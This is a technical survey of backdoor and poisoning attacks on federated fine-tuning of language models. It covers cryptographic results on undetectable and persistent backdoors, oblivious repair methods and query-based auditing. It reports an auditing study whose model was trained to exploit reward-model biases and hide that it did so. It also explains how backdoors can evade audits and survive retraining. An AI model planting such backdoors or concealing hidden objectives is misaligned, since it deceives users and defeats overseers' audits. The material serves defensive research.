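# Detecting and repairing poisoned federated language models after deployment

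## How a federated language model is trained, poisoned and inspected

Federated learning is a way for several parties to train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. Each party keeps its own records, trains a copy of the model on them and sends back only the resulting changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A coordinator averages those changes into a shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the method and introduced its standard algorithm, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because what people type would help train a keyboard's next-word prediction but is too private to collect. They called the phones clients and the coordinator the server. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes a production system of this kind for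 Android phones, with a keyboard among its applications.

When the shared model is a large language model, the typical client is an organisation, such as a hospital or a bank, that law or contract forbids from sharing its documents. There may be ten clients instead of ten million. The privacy that attracts these clients also makes the model vulnerable, because only the client sees what it trains on. In a poisoning attack, a malicious client corrupts its training data, or the update it sends, so that the global model (the shared model produced by averaging) learns behaviour the attacker wants. The other clients then receive the poisoned model without having seen the data or update that corrupted it.

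### One round of training

Sending billions of parameters back and forth would be slow and expensive, so the clients usually train an adapter, a small set of added weights, and leave the original model alone. The common form is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, set it out as follows. Where the original model has a weight matrix $W_0$, the adapted model uses

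$$W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

Training keeps $W_0$ frozen and changes only $B$ and $A$, two thin matrices that share a small dimension $r$. The scaling factor $\alpha$ is fixed. This leaves far fewer parameters to train. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used an adapter with 16.8 million parameters for a version of Llama 2 with over 6.7 billion, or about a quarter of one per cent.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, describe a round of federated fine-tuning in terms that fit most such systems:

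1. The server sends the current global adapter to each client. The clients already have the frozen base model.
2. Each client trains that adapter on its own data.
3. Each client sends its trained adapter back.
4. The server averages what it receives into a new global adapter, and the next round begins.

The average gives more weight to clients with more data. If client $k$ has $n_k$ training examples, all $K$ clients together have $n$, and $P_k^t$ is the adapter that client $k$ returns in round $t$, then

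$$P^{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, P_k^{t}.$$

The server has no access to the clients' data, so it cannot verify the $n_k$ that each client reports. Systems that train on phones pick a random fraction of the clients for each round, whereas experiments with language models often use every client in every round, for 20 to 100 rounds.

### Ten clients, one attacker

Suppose ten clients, one of them an attacker, have equal amounts of data, so each has a weight of 1/10. Let $x$ measure how far the global adapter has moved towards the attacker's behaviour, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as far as the attacker would take it alone). Assume the nine honest clients leave their copies at 0 and the attacker trains its copy to 1. Averaging then gives $x = (1 + 9 \times 0)/10 = 0.1$, which removes nine tenths of the attacker's change.

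In the next round everyone starts from 0.1. The attacker again returns 1, the others return 0.1, and the average is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$. After $t$ rounds

$$x_t = 1 - 0.9^t,$$

which gives 0.41 after five rounds, 0.65 after ten and 0.88 after twenty. A client that attacks once leaves a trace. A client that attacks every time gets most of what it wanted.

Honest training may also weaken the behaviour. If each honest client shrinks $x$ by a tenth per round, the recursion becomes $x_{t+1} = 0.1 + 0.81x_t$, and $x$ settles near 0.53. Once the attacker leaves, $x$ halves about every seven rounds. But if honest training doesn't change $x$, for example because no honest example resembles the attacker's, $x$ stays where the attacker left it. Much of the disagreement over whether further training cleans a poisoned model is about how much honest training shrinks $x$.

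A real adapter has millions of parameters, and the planted behaviour does not increase in proportion to $x$. Biswas and colleagues studied sixteen parties, one of them malicious, who exchange adapters directly without a server. For about twelve rounds, the planted behaviour was as rare among the honest parties as in a run without an attacker, and then it became much more common. A test for the behaviour in round ten would therefore have missed the attack.

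Dilution can also suppress the planted behaviour almost completely. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) ran ten clients for a hundred rounds and poisoned a tenth of the examples held by some of them. With one poisoned client, the planted behaviour appeared on fewer than 1% of the test prompts meant to provoke it. With four, it appeared on more than 60%. Repetition over a hundred rounds did not make the lone client's poison effective. In terms of the toy model, its push was weak and the pull against it was strong, because nine tenths of its own data and all of the other nine clients' data were clean.

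The evidence on what happens after an attacker leaves is also mixed. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) states that the effect of a single attacking client may fade over later rounds as the model forgets it. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of attacks, reports a case in which the planted behaviour stayed above 95% for 200 rounds after the attackers stopped. They had controlled a tenth of the clients and sent manipulated updates. The models were an LSTM and ALBERT, both much smaller than current language models, so the result shows that a planted behaviour can persist but is little evidence of how often it would in a larger model.

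### Poisoned data and manipulated updates

An attacker inside a federation can add bad examples to its own dataset and then train exactly as the protocol requires, or it can tamper with the parameters before sending them. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning of Large Language Models* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) uses the usual names for these attacks, data poisoning and model poisoning.

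Model poisoning is the stronger of the two, because a client that controls its update directly can counteract the dilution described above. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the term, compared the two on a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants. Making the planted behaviour appear half the time took 400 compromised participants with poisoned data alone, but only eight when they manipulated their updates. That result concerns small models from before the present generation, but the reason for it has not changed. Averaging is a linear operation, and a client chooses what it contributes to the average.

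Data poisoning has the advantage of needing no malicious client. Companies collect user conversations and crowd-sourced text, and an outsider can plant examples there for an honest client to pick up. When Zhao and colleagues spread poisoned examples evenly over all ten clients in their experiment, a 2% share was enough to make the planted behaviour appear on over 70% of the relevant prompts. An investigator who traced the damage to one client would have found that it had followed the rules, and removing it would have left nine more with the same contamination.

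The server can also poison the model. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) presents an attack in which the server does this with material it reconstructs from the clients' updates. An audit that relies entirely on the server's records assumes that the server is honest.

### Damage with and without a trigger

Both routes can lead to either of two kinds of harm, and the kind of harm matters more for an audit than the route.

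A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. In a harmless example from Biswas and colleagues, a backdoored model answers normally when asked about the advantages of digital technologies in the classroom. If the question includes the trigger, the made-up word "BadMagic", the model replies that it does not have the capability to follow the instruction. Zhao and colleagues used an ordinary word, "Firstly", as their trigger. A trigger can also be a phrase, a topic or a context.

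If the attacker had left out the made-up word and trained the model to decline all questions about classrooms, every teacher who used the model would run into the refusal, as would anyone who tried a few classroom questions before release. This is untriggered damage, which is harm that appears on ordinary prompts. More serious forms include a general loss of refusals, which Ye and colleagues produced in federated models.

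NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes a similar distinction in its taxonomy of attacks. Availability poisoning degrades a model on all inputs and usually shows up in standard performance metrics, while targeted and backdoor poisoning affect a small set of inputs. These categories fit imperfectly, since a model that has lost its refusals may still score well on accuracy. Detecting that damage requires testing the model with harmful requests, but testers can use any standard list and don't need to guess a secret trigger.

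The usual measure of all this is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test prompts on which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) gives a formal version. Let $F'$ be the suspect model, $\tau(x)$ the prompt $x$ with the trigger inserted, $y^{\text{atk}}(x)$ the output the attacker wants, and $\mathcal{T}$ the set of test prompts. Then

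$$\text{ASR}_{\text{with trigger}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{T}} \mathbf{1}\big[F'(\tau(x)) = y^{\text{atk}}(x)\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the output matches and 0 if it does not. Replacing $\tau(x)$ with plain $x$ gives the ASR without the trigger. Free text rarely matches a target word for word, so researchers commonly relax the equality; Biswas and colleagues, for instance, look for phrases that signal a refusal.

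Chen and colleagues reported both rates for models trained with ten clients, up to four of them malicious. The figures below are for Llama 2 under BadNets, a classic attack that uses fixed trigger words. The last two columns come from runs in which the server tried to filter out malicious updates before averaging.

| Behaviour the attacker wanted | No filter, without trigger | No filter, with trigger | Filter, without trigger | Filter, with trigger |
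|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment in answers | 0% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Refusing to answer | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Complying with harmful requests | 44% | 48% | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong sentiment label | 51% | 73% | 34% | 46% |

The first two rows are backdoors in the strict sense, since those models pass tests on ordinary prompts. The third row was an attempted backdoor that mostly caused damage even without the trigger. The percentages move in steps of about one point, which implies roughly a hundred test prompts, so a gap of four points means little. Chen and colleagues explain that the attack teaches the model to comply in general, not just in response to a particular trigger.

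The bottom row shows why an ASR needs a baseline. This kind of sentiment test has two possible answers, and a model will often give the attacker's preferred one for reasons unrelated to poisoning. The proper comparison is with a clean control, a model trained in the same way without the poisoned examples. The filtered runs are the closest thing to one here. The absolute numbers also call for some caution, because the models had problems beyond the backdoor. Chen and colleagues report a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, where lower is better) of over 250,000 for the unfiltered model, while a healthy model of this size would normally score in the tens at most.

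### What an auditor may hold afterwards

A post-hoc audit is an examination of a trained model to find out whether someone poisoned it. What it can achieve depends on the resources available to the auditor.

| Material | What it allows | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Query access | Sending prompts and reading the answers | Any user of the deployed model |
| Weights | Reading parameters and internal activations | The server and the clients |
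| Original base model | Isolating what federated training added | The server and the clients |
| Past global checkpoints | Finding the round in which a behaviour appeared | The server, if it saved them |
| Individual updates | Comparing clients and linking a change to its source | The server, unless it deleted them or never saw them |
| Client data | Finding the poisoned examples; training a clean control | Each client, for its own data only |

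An auditor who can only query the model has black-box access, and one who can also read its weights and activations has white-box access. The base model can serve as a reference model, a trusted version to compare with the suspect one. The comparison is imperfect because the difference between the base and final models combines everything learned from honest clients with whatever the attacker added, without showing which changes came from which source. A clean control, trained without the attacker, would separate them, but training one requires the clients' data, which the server never has.

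Whether a server keeps individual updates depends on policy and engineering. McMahan and colleagues argued that updates should be ephemeral, since the server has no reason to store them after applying them. Deleting them is good privacy practice, but it also destroys evidence. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning on-Device Personalization* (2021) contrasts a production system that adds up results in memory and stores only the total, leaving no per-device logs, with its own design, which keeps each device's results. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) compares two designs that differ in how long uploads stay on the server before it combines them. Even a server that keeps updates might hold very little of use if it keeps only the last few rounds. Zhao and colleagues found that the backdoor's mark on the updates rises early, peaks and then decays, because once the model has learned a client's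 data, that client's updates change the model little.

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the client updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) proposed it for federated learning. In a common construction, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each masked update looks like noise, but the masks cancel in the total. In the ten-client example, the server would learn that the updates along $x$ add up to 1, but it could not tell whether one attacker contributed 1 or ten clients contributed 0.1 each. Bagdasaryan and colleagues pointed out that this makes attacks easier because the server can neither spot an anomalous update nor trace it to a participant. Filters like the one Chen and colleagues tested assume that the server sees every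 update, so combining them with secure aggregation requires some compromise.

The server can still save the global model after every round under secure aggregation, because it has to compute that model anyway. An auditor of a federated language model therefore usually has the final weights, the base model and perhaps a series of checkpoints, but no training data and often no individual updates. With this limited access, the auditor has to work out whether anyone poisoned the model, whether the server can repair it without starting again, and how to check that the repair worked when only the attacker knows the trigger.

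## What mathematical results say about detecting and removing backdoors

If a server runs every published test on a suspect model and finds nothing, the model may be clean or the tests may be too weak. Cryptographers face the same problem with ciphers, so they prove that anyone who could break a cipher could also solve a mathematical problem that no one has yet solved. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses this method to prove that some backdoors are undetectable by any practical audit. Later work shows that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether one exists. Both kinds of result assume simplified models and attackers with specific powers, so their value here depends on how closely a federated language model fits those assumptions.

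### What "undetectable" means

The 2022 paper describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, and anyone who has it can get an application approved by making a tiny change, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. The bank finds nothing wrong when it tests the model on past applications, because none of them contains the change.

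Let $h$ be the classifier that honest training would produce, answering $+1$ or $-1$, and let $\tilde h$ be the one the attacker delivers. The key turns any input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ with

$$\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x), \qquad \|x - x'\| \le \gamma,$$

so the small change from $x$ to $x'$ acts as the trigger. An audit is any algorithm $A$ that examines a model and outputs 1 if it judges the model backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every $A$ that runs in a practical (polynomial) amount of time,

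$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1] - \Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\big| \le n^{-\omega(1)}.$$

The left side is the gap between the rates at which the audit flags clean and backdoored models. As $n$ (roughly the length of the secret) grows, the right side shrinks faster than any power of $1/n$. If a coin toss decides which model the auditor receives, a gap of 0.02 lets the auditor guess right 51% of the time, and a gap of zero leaves the auditor at 50%, no better than chance.

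Goldwasser and colleagues apply this definition at two levels of access. Black-box undetectability holds against audits that can only query the model, and white-box undetectability holds even against audits that read every weight. Both versions cover audits that nobody has invented yet, whereas experiments can test only existing ones. But the theorems establish only that undetectable backdoors exist, so audits may still detect ordinary ones.

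The definition also excludes untriggered damage. If a poisoned model misbehaves on 5% of ordinary prompts and a clean one never does, an auditor who tries 60 such prompts will miss the damage less than 5% of the time ($0.95^{60} \approx 0.046$). Queries alone easily distinguish such a model from a clean one, so no undetectability theorem can apply to it.

### The theorems and their assumptions

The black-box theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Nearly all of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. If it holds, for every training procedure there is a backdoor that no efficient audit can detect by querying the model. The proof ties the trigger to a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of the key can produce. An auditor who found even one input on which the backdoored model differed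 from the original would have forged a signature.

The difficulty of finding a backdoor by trying inputs depends on the length of its secret. In a simplified version of the construction, any given input sets off the backdoor with probability $2^{-n}$. With $n = 100$, an auditor who had tried a billion inputs a second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in 3,000 of triggering it. The triggers in federated experiments are much simpler. Zhao and colleagues used the word "Firstly", and an auditor could try every word in a 100,000-word dictionary in an afternoon, though recognising the planted behaviour would be a separate problem.

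Reading the weights helps only partly against the signature-based backdoor. An auditor may be able to see that the model contains a mechanism that doesn't belong there, since the construction isn't designed to hide it, but finding an input that activates it is infeasible even with the weights. An audit that works by reconstructing the trigger could therefore fail on a model that a structural inspection would flag. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone produce new ones. An investigator who recovered a few from a query log could show that the backdoor exists but couldn't build a general test from them.

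The white-box theorem is stronger but much narrower. It covers random Fourier features, an older kind of network with one hidden layer whose weights are drawn at random and then fixed, so training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient auditor can tell the result from an honestly trained model, even given the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices are hard even for quantum computers, an assumption that also underlies post-quantum encryption. A companion result covers a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which are common in deep learning and output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise. It assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of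 detecting a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of noisy data, is hard.

The tradeoff for this undetectability is that anyone who sees a single ordinary input beside its triggered version can work out the key and use the backdoor on any input.

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extended white-box undetectability to any neural network whose maker obfuscates it before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand its code. They also extended the idea to language models using steganography, which hides messages in innocent-looking text. They call their constructions "purely theoretical" and consider white-box undetectability unlikely for arbitrary training without the obfuscation step. That condition matters in a federation because clients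 need ordinary weights that they can train, so an obfuscated network would stand out even before anyone looked for a backdoor.

| Result | Models covered | What the auditor sees | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Answers to queries | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random Fourier features | One hidden layer, random and untrained | Weights and training data | Lattice problems are hard |
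| Goldwasser and colleagues, random ReLU | One hidden layer, random and untrained | Weights and training data | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Neural networks obfuscated before release | Weights of the obfuscated network | One-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist |

### Persistence under gradient descent

A defender who cannot find a backdoor might still hope that further training would wear it away. Goldwasser and colleagues address this with a theorem about gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly moves the weights $w$ a small step against the gradient of a loss function $\ell$. They call a network persistent if

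$$\nabla \ell(w) = 0.$$

At such a point each step has length zero, so further steps don't change the network. They prove that anyone can convert a neural network into another that computes exactly the same function, is larger only by a constant factor, has one more layer, and is persistent for every loss function. The conversion adds redundancy, so slightly changing any one weight doesn't affect the output.

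Training an adapter instead of the full model wouldn't escape this. If $G$ is the gradient with respect to a weight matrix $W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, then the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial B} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,G A^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial A} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^{\top} G.$$

Both are zero when $G$ is zero. An adapter normally starts with $B = 0$ so that it changes nothing at first, and here $B$ would stay at zero.

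Taken literally, though, the theorem describes a network that ignores all further training, including training that would improve it. Every honest client would see that its loss wasn't falling, and the federation would have no reason to keep using the model. The proof also relies on units that switch between 0 and 1, whereas language models consist mostly of units whose output varies smoothly, because gradient descent needs nonzero gradients.

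The same paper contains a less general but more relevant observation, that most natural versions of the signature-based backdoor also survive gradient descent, even when the rest of the network is not frozen. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can only train on inputs without it. On those inputs, the part of the network that checks for the trigger always gives the same negative result, so its weights receive no gradient. In the ten-client example, this is the case where honest training leaves $x$, the progress towards the attacker's behaviour, unchanged. In a real language model, the planted behaviour may share weights with ordinary skills, and training can then disturb it by accident, so how long it lasts has to be measured.

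Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box backdoors would persist through later training. These random-feature backdoors sit in weights that the original algorithm never trains, and the paper does not prove that they would survive if someone trained those weights.

### Clients, servers and base-model suppliers

The attacker in these proofs trains the whole model or at least chooses the randomness that goes into it. Whether the theorems apply to a federation therefore has to be inferred from what each participant controls, and the answer differs for a client, a server and the supplier of the base model.

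The theorems apply least to a client that only poisons its data. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that data poisoning is probably not undetectable in the white-box sense. They point to spectral defences, which look for a statistical trace that poisoned examples leave in a model's internal representations. They base this on earlier experiments and do not prove it. Even if the trace exists, a federated auditor may be unable to look for it, because spectral defences examine the training examples, which the server never has.

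A client that manipulates its updates has more freedom, because it can counteract the averaging. It still has to work within an adapter of fixed shape, on top of weights it didn't choose, and other clients will continue training afterward. No theorem here proves or rules out that such a client could plant a white-box undetectable backdoor.

The server is closer to the white-box attacker, because it usually chooses the random numbers that initialise the adapter, and tampering with randomness was all that attacker needed. But the clients then train the adapter for many rounds, and whether a backdoor would persist through that training is an open question. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that proving a training run followed the rules isn't enough if the trainer picked the random numbers. They suggest that several parties generate the numbers jointly, so that one honest party is sufficient.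 The clients of a federation could do this, but they would still be exposed if the server hosted the finished model and allowed only queries, because it could deploy any model it liked. For a classifier, the black-box theorem would then apply in full.

The best match is the supplier of the base model, who controls all of the model's training before the federation exists. If the supplier plants a backdoor, every client loads it, and adapter training doesn't change the frozen weights that carry it. An auditor can't isolate the backdoor by comparing the final model with the base, the usual reference, because both contain it. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues claim to extend white-box undetectability to pre-trained image classifiers, including Vision Transformers. They argue that distinguishing a backdoored model from a copy with random noise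 added to its weights is at least as hard as sparse PCA. An auditor with the original weights would still notice that someone had altered them, but there may be no trustworthy original when the supplier is the attacker.

The theorems are much less informative about the malicious client that most federated defences are designed to stop than about a party that many federations trust without question.

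### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A backdoor that can't be detected may still be possible to remove. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing one's hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none. Two of them had also worked on the undetectability theorems.

They illustrate the principle with a faulty program $P$ that adds and subtracts numbers modulo $n$, so that results wrap around like hours on a clock. It gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random, and nobody knows which. To compute $x + y$, the defender doesn't ask for it directly. It picks a random number $u$ and computes

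$$C(x,+,y) = P\big(P(x,+,u),\,+,\,P(y,-,u)\big).$$

If all three calls to $P$ are correct, the result is $(x+u)+(y-u) = x+y$. With $n=100$, $x=20$, $y=30$ and $u=57$, the two inner calls return 77 and 73, and their sum is 150, which wraps around to 50.

Each call fails about 15% of the time, so the chance that at least one of the three fails is at most $3 \times 15\% = 45\%$. A single run of $C$ may therefore be less reliable than $P$. But the errors now depend on $u$ instead of on $x$ and $y$, so every pair of numbers, including those that $P$ always got wrong, gets the correct answer in at least 55% of runs. The defender can repeat the calculation with a fresh $u$ each time and take the majority answer. In the worst case, 101 repetitions leave an error rate of about 16%, and 1,001 repetitions bring it below 0.1%. If the three calls fail independently, a run succeeds with probability $0.85^3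 \approx 61\%$, and 101 repetitions reduce the error rate to about 1%.

The defender never tries to find out which inputs $P$ gets wrong, but the method depends on the errors being scattered. If an attacker corrupted every sum that begins with 20, only one first number in a hundred would be affected, but the call $P(20,+,u)$ would fail for every $u$, and so would the correction. Against a deliberate attacker, the defender has to choose its queries so that each one, taken alone, looks like a random input unrelated to the question it wants answered.

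This requirement distinguishes the approach from randomized smoothing, a simpler defence in which the defender adds noise to the input several times and averages the model's answers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that smoothing neutralises a backdoor if the noise is much larger than the change that activates it. However, an attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a larger trigger, and one who wants to control a particular input can corrupt the model's answers on all nearby inputs, so that every noisy copy gets the same bad answer.

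### Canonicalization

A defender who can't detect backdoors needs some other definition of success. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues propose canonicalization, which means replacing the suspect model with one that the attacker had no say in choosing. Many different models can be accurate on a given task, and a backdoor attack amounts to picking a bad one from among them. The defender instead specifies in advance a distribution of acceptable models, $\mathcal{G}^{\text{ideal}}$, which depends on the task but not on the suspect model $\tilde f$. One natural choice is whatever honest training would have produced. A procedure that takes $\tilde f$ and outputs a model with distribution $\mathcal{G}$ is secure if its output is accurate and

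$$\lambda(\mathcal{G},\, \mathcal{G}^{\text{ideal}}) \le \mu(s)$$

for every sufficiently accurate $\tilde f$, backdoored or not. Here $\lambda$ measures how far apart two distributions are, and $\mu(s)$ becomes negligible as the defender increases the security parameter $s$. The repaired model may still make mistakes. They will be essentially the same mistakes whatever the attacker did, which also makes the definition attractive as a standard for testing repairs.

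The suspect model must already be accurate on average, but the defender can check this with a modest number of trusted labelled examples. A model that makes many errors on inputs without the trigger would fail that check. The only assumption the defender must accept without checking is about the task itself.

The paper distinguishes global mitigation, which produces a complete clean model, from local mitigation, which produces a clean answer to one input at a time. Its global method applies to functions made up of a limited number of components, each with noticeable weight, such as shallow decision trees. An accurate model must contain all the true function's components, because omitting one would reduce accuracy by more than the defender allows. The defender queries the suspect model to list its components, discards their weights and estimates new ones from fresh examples. The attacker can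 influence neither the list nor the new weights. For decision trees whose depth grows like $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of input variables, this takes polynomial time, while the standard way to learn them from examples alone takes time that grows like $n^{\log n}$.

Local mitigation is easiest to see for linear functions. The defender wants the correct answer at a point $x^*$, where the attacker may have corrupted the model's output. It draws two random points on a line through $x^*$, each individually uniform over the input space. Because the model is right almost everywhere, its answers at both points are probably right. The defender uses the straight line through these answers to estimate the value at $x^*$, repeats this with other pairs and takes the median estimate. This method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't increase with $n$.

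The method requires a very accurate model because small errors at the two points grow as the line extends. An answer within $\delta$ of the truth requires a model accurate to within $\delta/20n$ on most inputs, where $n$ is the number of input variables. With 100 variables, the model's error must be 2,000 times smaller than the error allowed in the answer. A second version reduces this growth if the noise in the true labels is benign, but it needs labelled examples. For polynomials of degree $d$, the error can grow by a factor of order $(nd^2)^d$.

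### Why the true task needs structure

All these methods use a known relation between the right answer to one question and the right answers to others. Without such a relation, querying the suspect model is of little use. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues demonstrate this with a function that assigns 0 or 1 to each input by an independent coin toss. A defender who knows its value on a million inputs has learned nothing about its value on the next. Querying the suspect model then gives no advantage over collecting fresh labelled examples, and the defender might as well train a new model.

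That comparison with retraining is part of the problem's definition. A defender with enough data can always discard the suspect model and retrain, so mitigation is worthwhile only if it takes fewer resources. Retraining is especially demanding in a federation because the server has no training data and would have to ask the clients for another full run. This lack of data may also make it hard for the server to find the fresh examples that some of the methods need. If the server got them from the clients, a malicious client could corrupt them too, which would violate the assumption that the attacker has no control over the true task.

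Open-ended text has no known relation of the required kind. The sum of 20 and 30 can be computed from two sums involving a random number, but nobody has a rule for working out the right answer to a medical question from the right answers to randomly chosen questions. A defender can paraphrase the question and compare the replies, but this is closer to smoothing, because the paraphrases stay near the original. If the trigger is a topic, they all contain it. A majority vote also needs answers that match, and good replies to a prompt can differ in almost every word. The proofs also assume that inputs follow a known distribution, usually a uniform one, and prompts don't. The 2024 paper leaves open whether broader classes of real-world tasks have suitable structure. Some narrow uses of language models, such as arithmetic, do, but a backdoor that causes refusals or harmful compliance lies outside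 them.

### A game between attacker and defender

*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models the same problem as a game. As Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe it, the attacker chooses the task, including the true function $f$, from a class of functions that the defender knows. The defender receives a function $\tilde f$ that differs from $f$ on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, and must recover the true answer at a randomly chosen input $x^*$. It can read the code of $\tilde f$ but has no labelled examples of the true task. A class of functions is defendable if the defender can succeed with high probability.

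A class with only two functions is defendable. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1%. If the two functions differ on more than 2% of inputs, $\tilde f$ can be within 1% of only one of them, and the defender can identify which one by comparing answers on random inputs. If they differ on 2% or less, a random $x^*$ will rarely fall where they disagree, so the defender can use either function. The class of all possible functions is not defendable, because whatever answer the attacker substitutes at $x^*$, the result is still in the class, and the defender cannot detect the change from $\tilde f$.

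The positive results for this game depend heavily on choosing $x^*$ at random. If the two functions in the small class differed on a single input and the attacker could choose that input as the trigger, the defender could only guess. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead let nature set the task and the attacker pick the input. Their defender can only query the model, may have labelled examples, and settles for a canonical answer instead of the true one. A federated server, like the defender in the random-$x^*$ game, has the weights and no client data. But its attacker can choose the trigger, as in the 2024 mitigation paper, so neither set of positive results transfers directly.

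The negative results are easier to apply to language models. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved theirs only for a defender limited to queries, so repair might still take less work than retraining if the defender can read the model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for defenders with full access to the code, again using cryptographic obfuscation. For some classes of function, then, having the weights doesn't solve the defender's problem. It is unproven whether the functions that language models learn in practice belong to these classes.

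## Audits that only query the model

The simplest audit is to send the model prompts and read the answers. It works the same way whether the attacker was a client, the server or the supplier of the base model, but it can reveal a backdoor only if a test prompt happens to contain the trigger.

### How many prompts a random test needs

Suppose an auditor draws test prompts at random from a large collection, and a fraction $p$ of that collection contains the trigger. Assume for now that the backdoor works every time and that the auditor recognises the result. A single prompt misses the trigger with probability $1-p$, so $n$ independent prompts all miss it with probability

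$$(1-p)^n.$$

For a 95% chance of at least one hit, this has to be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms, and using $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$, gives

$$n \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

If the trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, an auditor needs about three million prompts for a 95% chance of including it. An auditor who used only one million would miss it 37% of the time. An auditor with the weights and some hardware could generate three million answers, but would then have to grade them. A grader that wrongly flags one clean answer in a thousand would flag about 3,000 clean answers along with about three real hits.

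If $n$ prompts produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For 1,000 prompts with no failures, the bound is about 0.3%.

The bound applies only to the collection the prompts came from. A made-up trigger such as "BadMagic" doesn't occur in ordinary collections, so $p$ is zero there and no number of prompts drawn from them will find it. The attacker can still include it in every prompt. A low failure rate on ordinary prompts therefore limits how often other users will set off the backdoor by accident, but not what the attacker can do with it.

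An audit needs more prompts when the backdoor or the grader is imperfect. If the trigger works with probability $a$ and the grader recognises the behaviour with probability $d$, the chance that a prompt reveals the backdoor falls from $p$ to $p \times a \times d$. Finding a trigger that appears in one prompt in 10,000 would take 30,000 prompts if both were perfect, but 75,000 if $a = 0.5$ and $d = 0.8$. The prompts also have to be independent, and paraphrases of the same question are not.

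Searching through a vocabulary improves the odds against single-word triggers, but no word list covers every topic or context that could serve as one.

### Damage that shows on ordinary prompts

Damage that needs no trigger avoids this problem because any prompt of the right kind tests for it. Ten harmful requests would almost certainly expose the poisoned Llama 2, which complied with 44% of such requests, and ordinary safety benchmarks contain hundreds.

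Milder damage is harder to detect because clean models also fail occasionally. If the base model complies with 1% of harmful requests and the federated model with 3%, the auditor needs roughly 770 requests per model for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. That difference wouldn't prove an attack, since benign fine-tuning can also weaken refusals. The benchmark also has to cover the right subject, because a model that gives bad advice about one drug could pass every standard test of refusals.

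### The blind auditing game

A skilled auditor follows up odd answers and forms theories about them, rather than drawing prompts at random. Researchers use auditing games to measure how well this works. One team plants a behaviour in a model, and another team looks for it without knowing what it is.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an influential game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model's hidden objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the original team planted this objective. The team first trained the model on fictional documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. It then trained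 the model to exploit those biases and to hide that it was doing so. Symptoms such as needless decimal places or an unprompted film recommendation could appear in ordinary conversation, but it was difficult to work out what connected them.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams in an earlier study found a model's hidden objective. That success rate doesn't apply to audits that only query the model, because the study also used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), automated agents attempted the same task, and their success depended on interpretability and a tool for searching the training data, which a federated server doesn't have.

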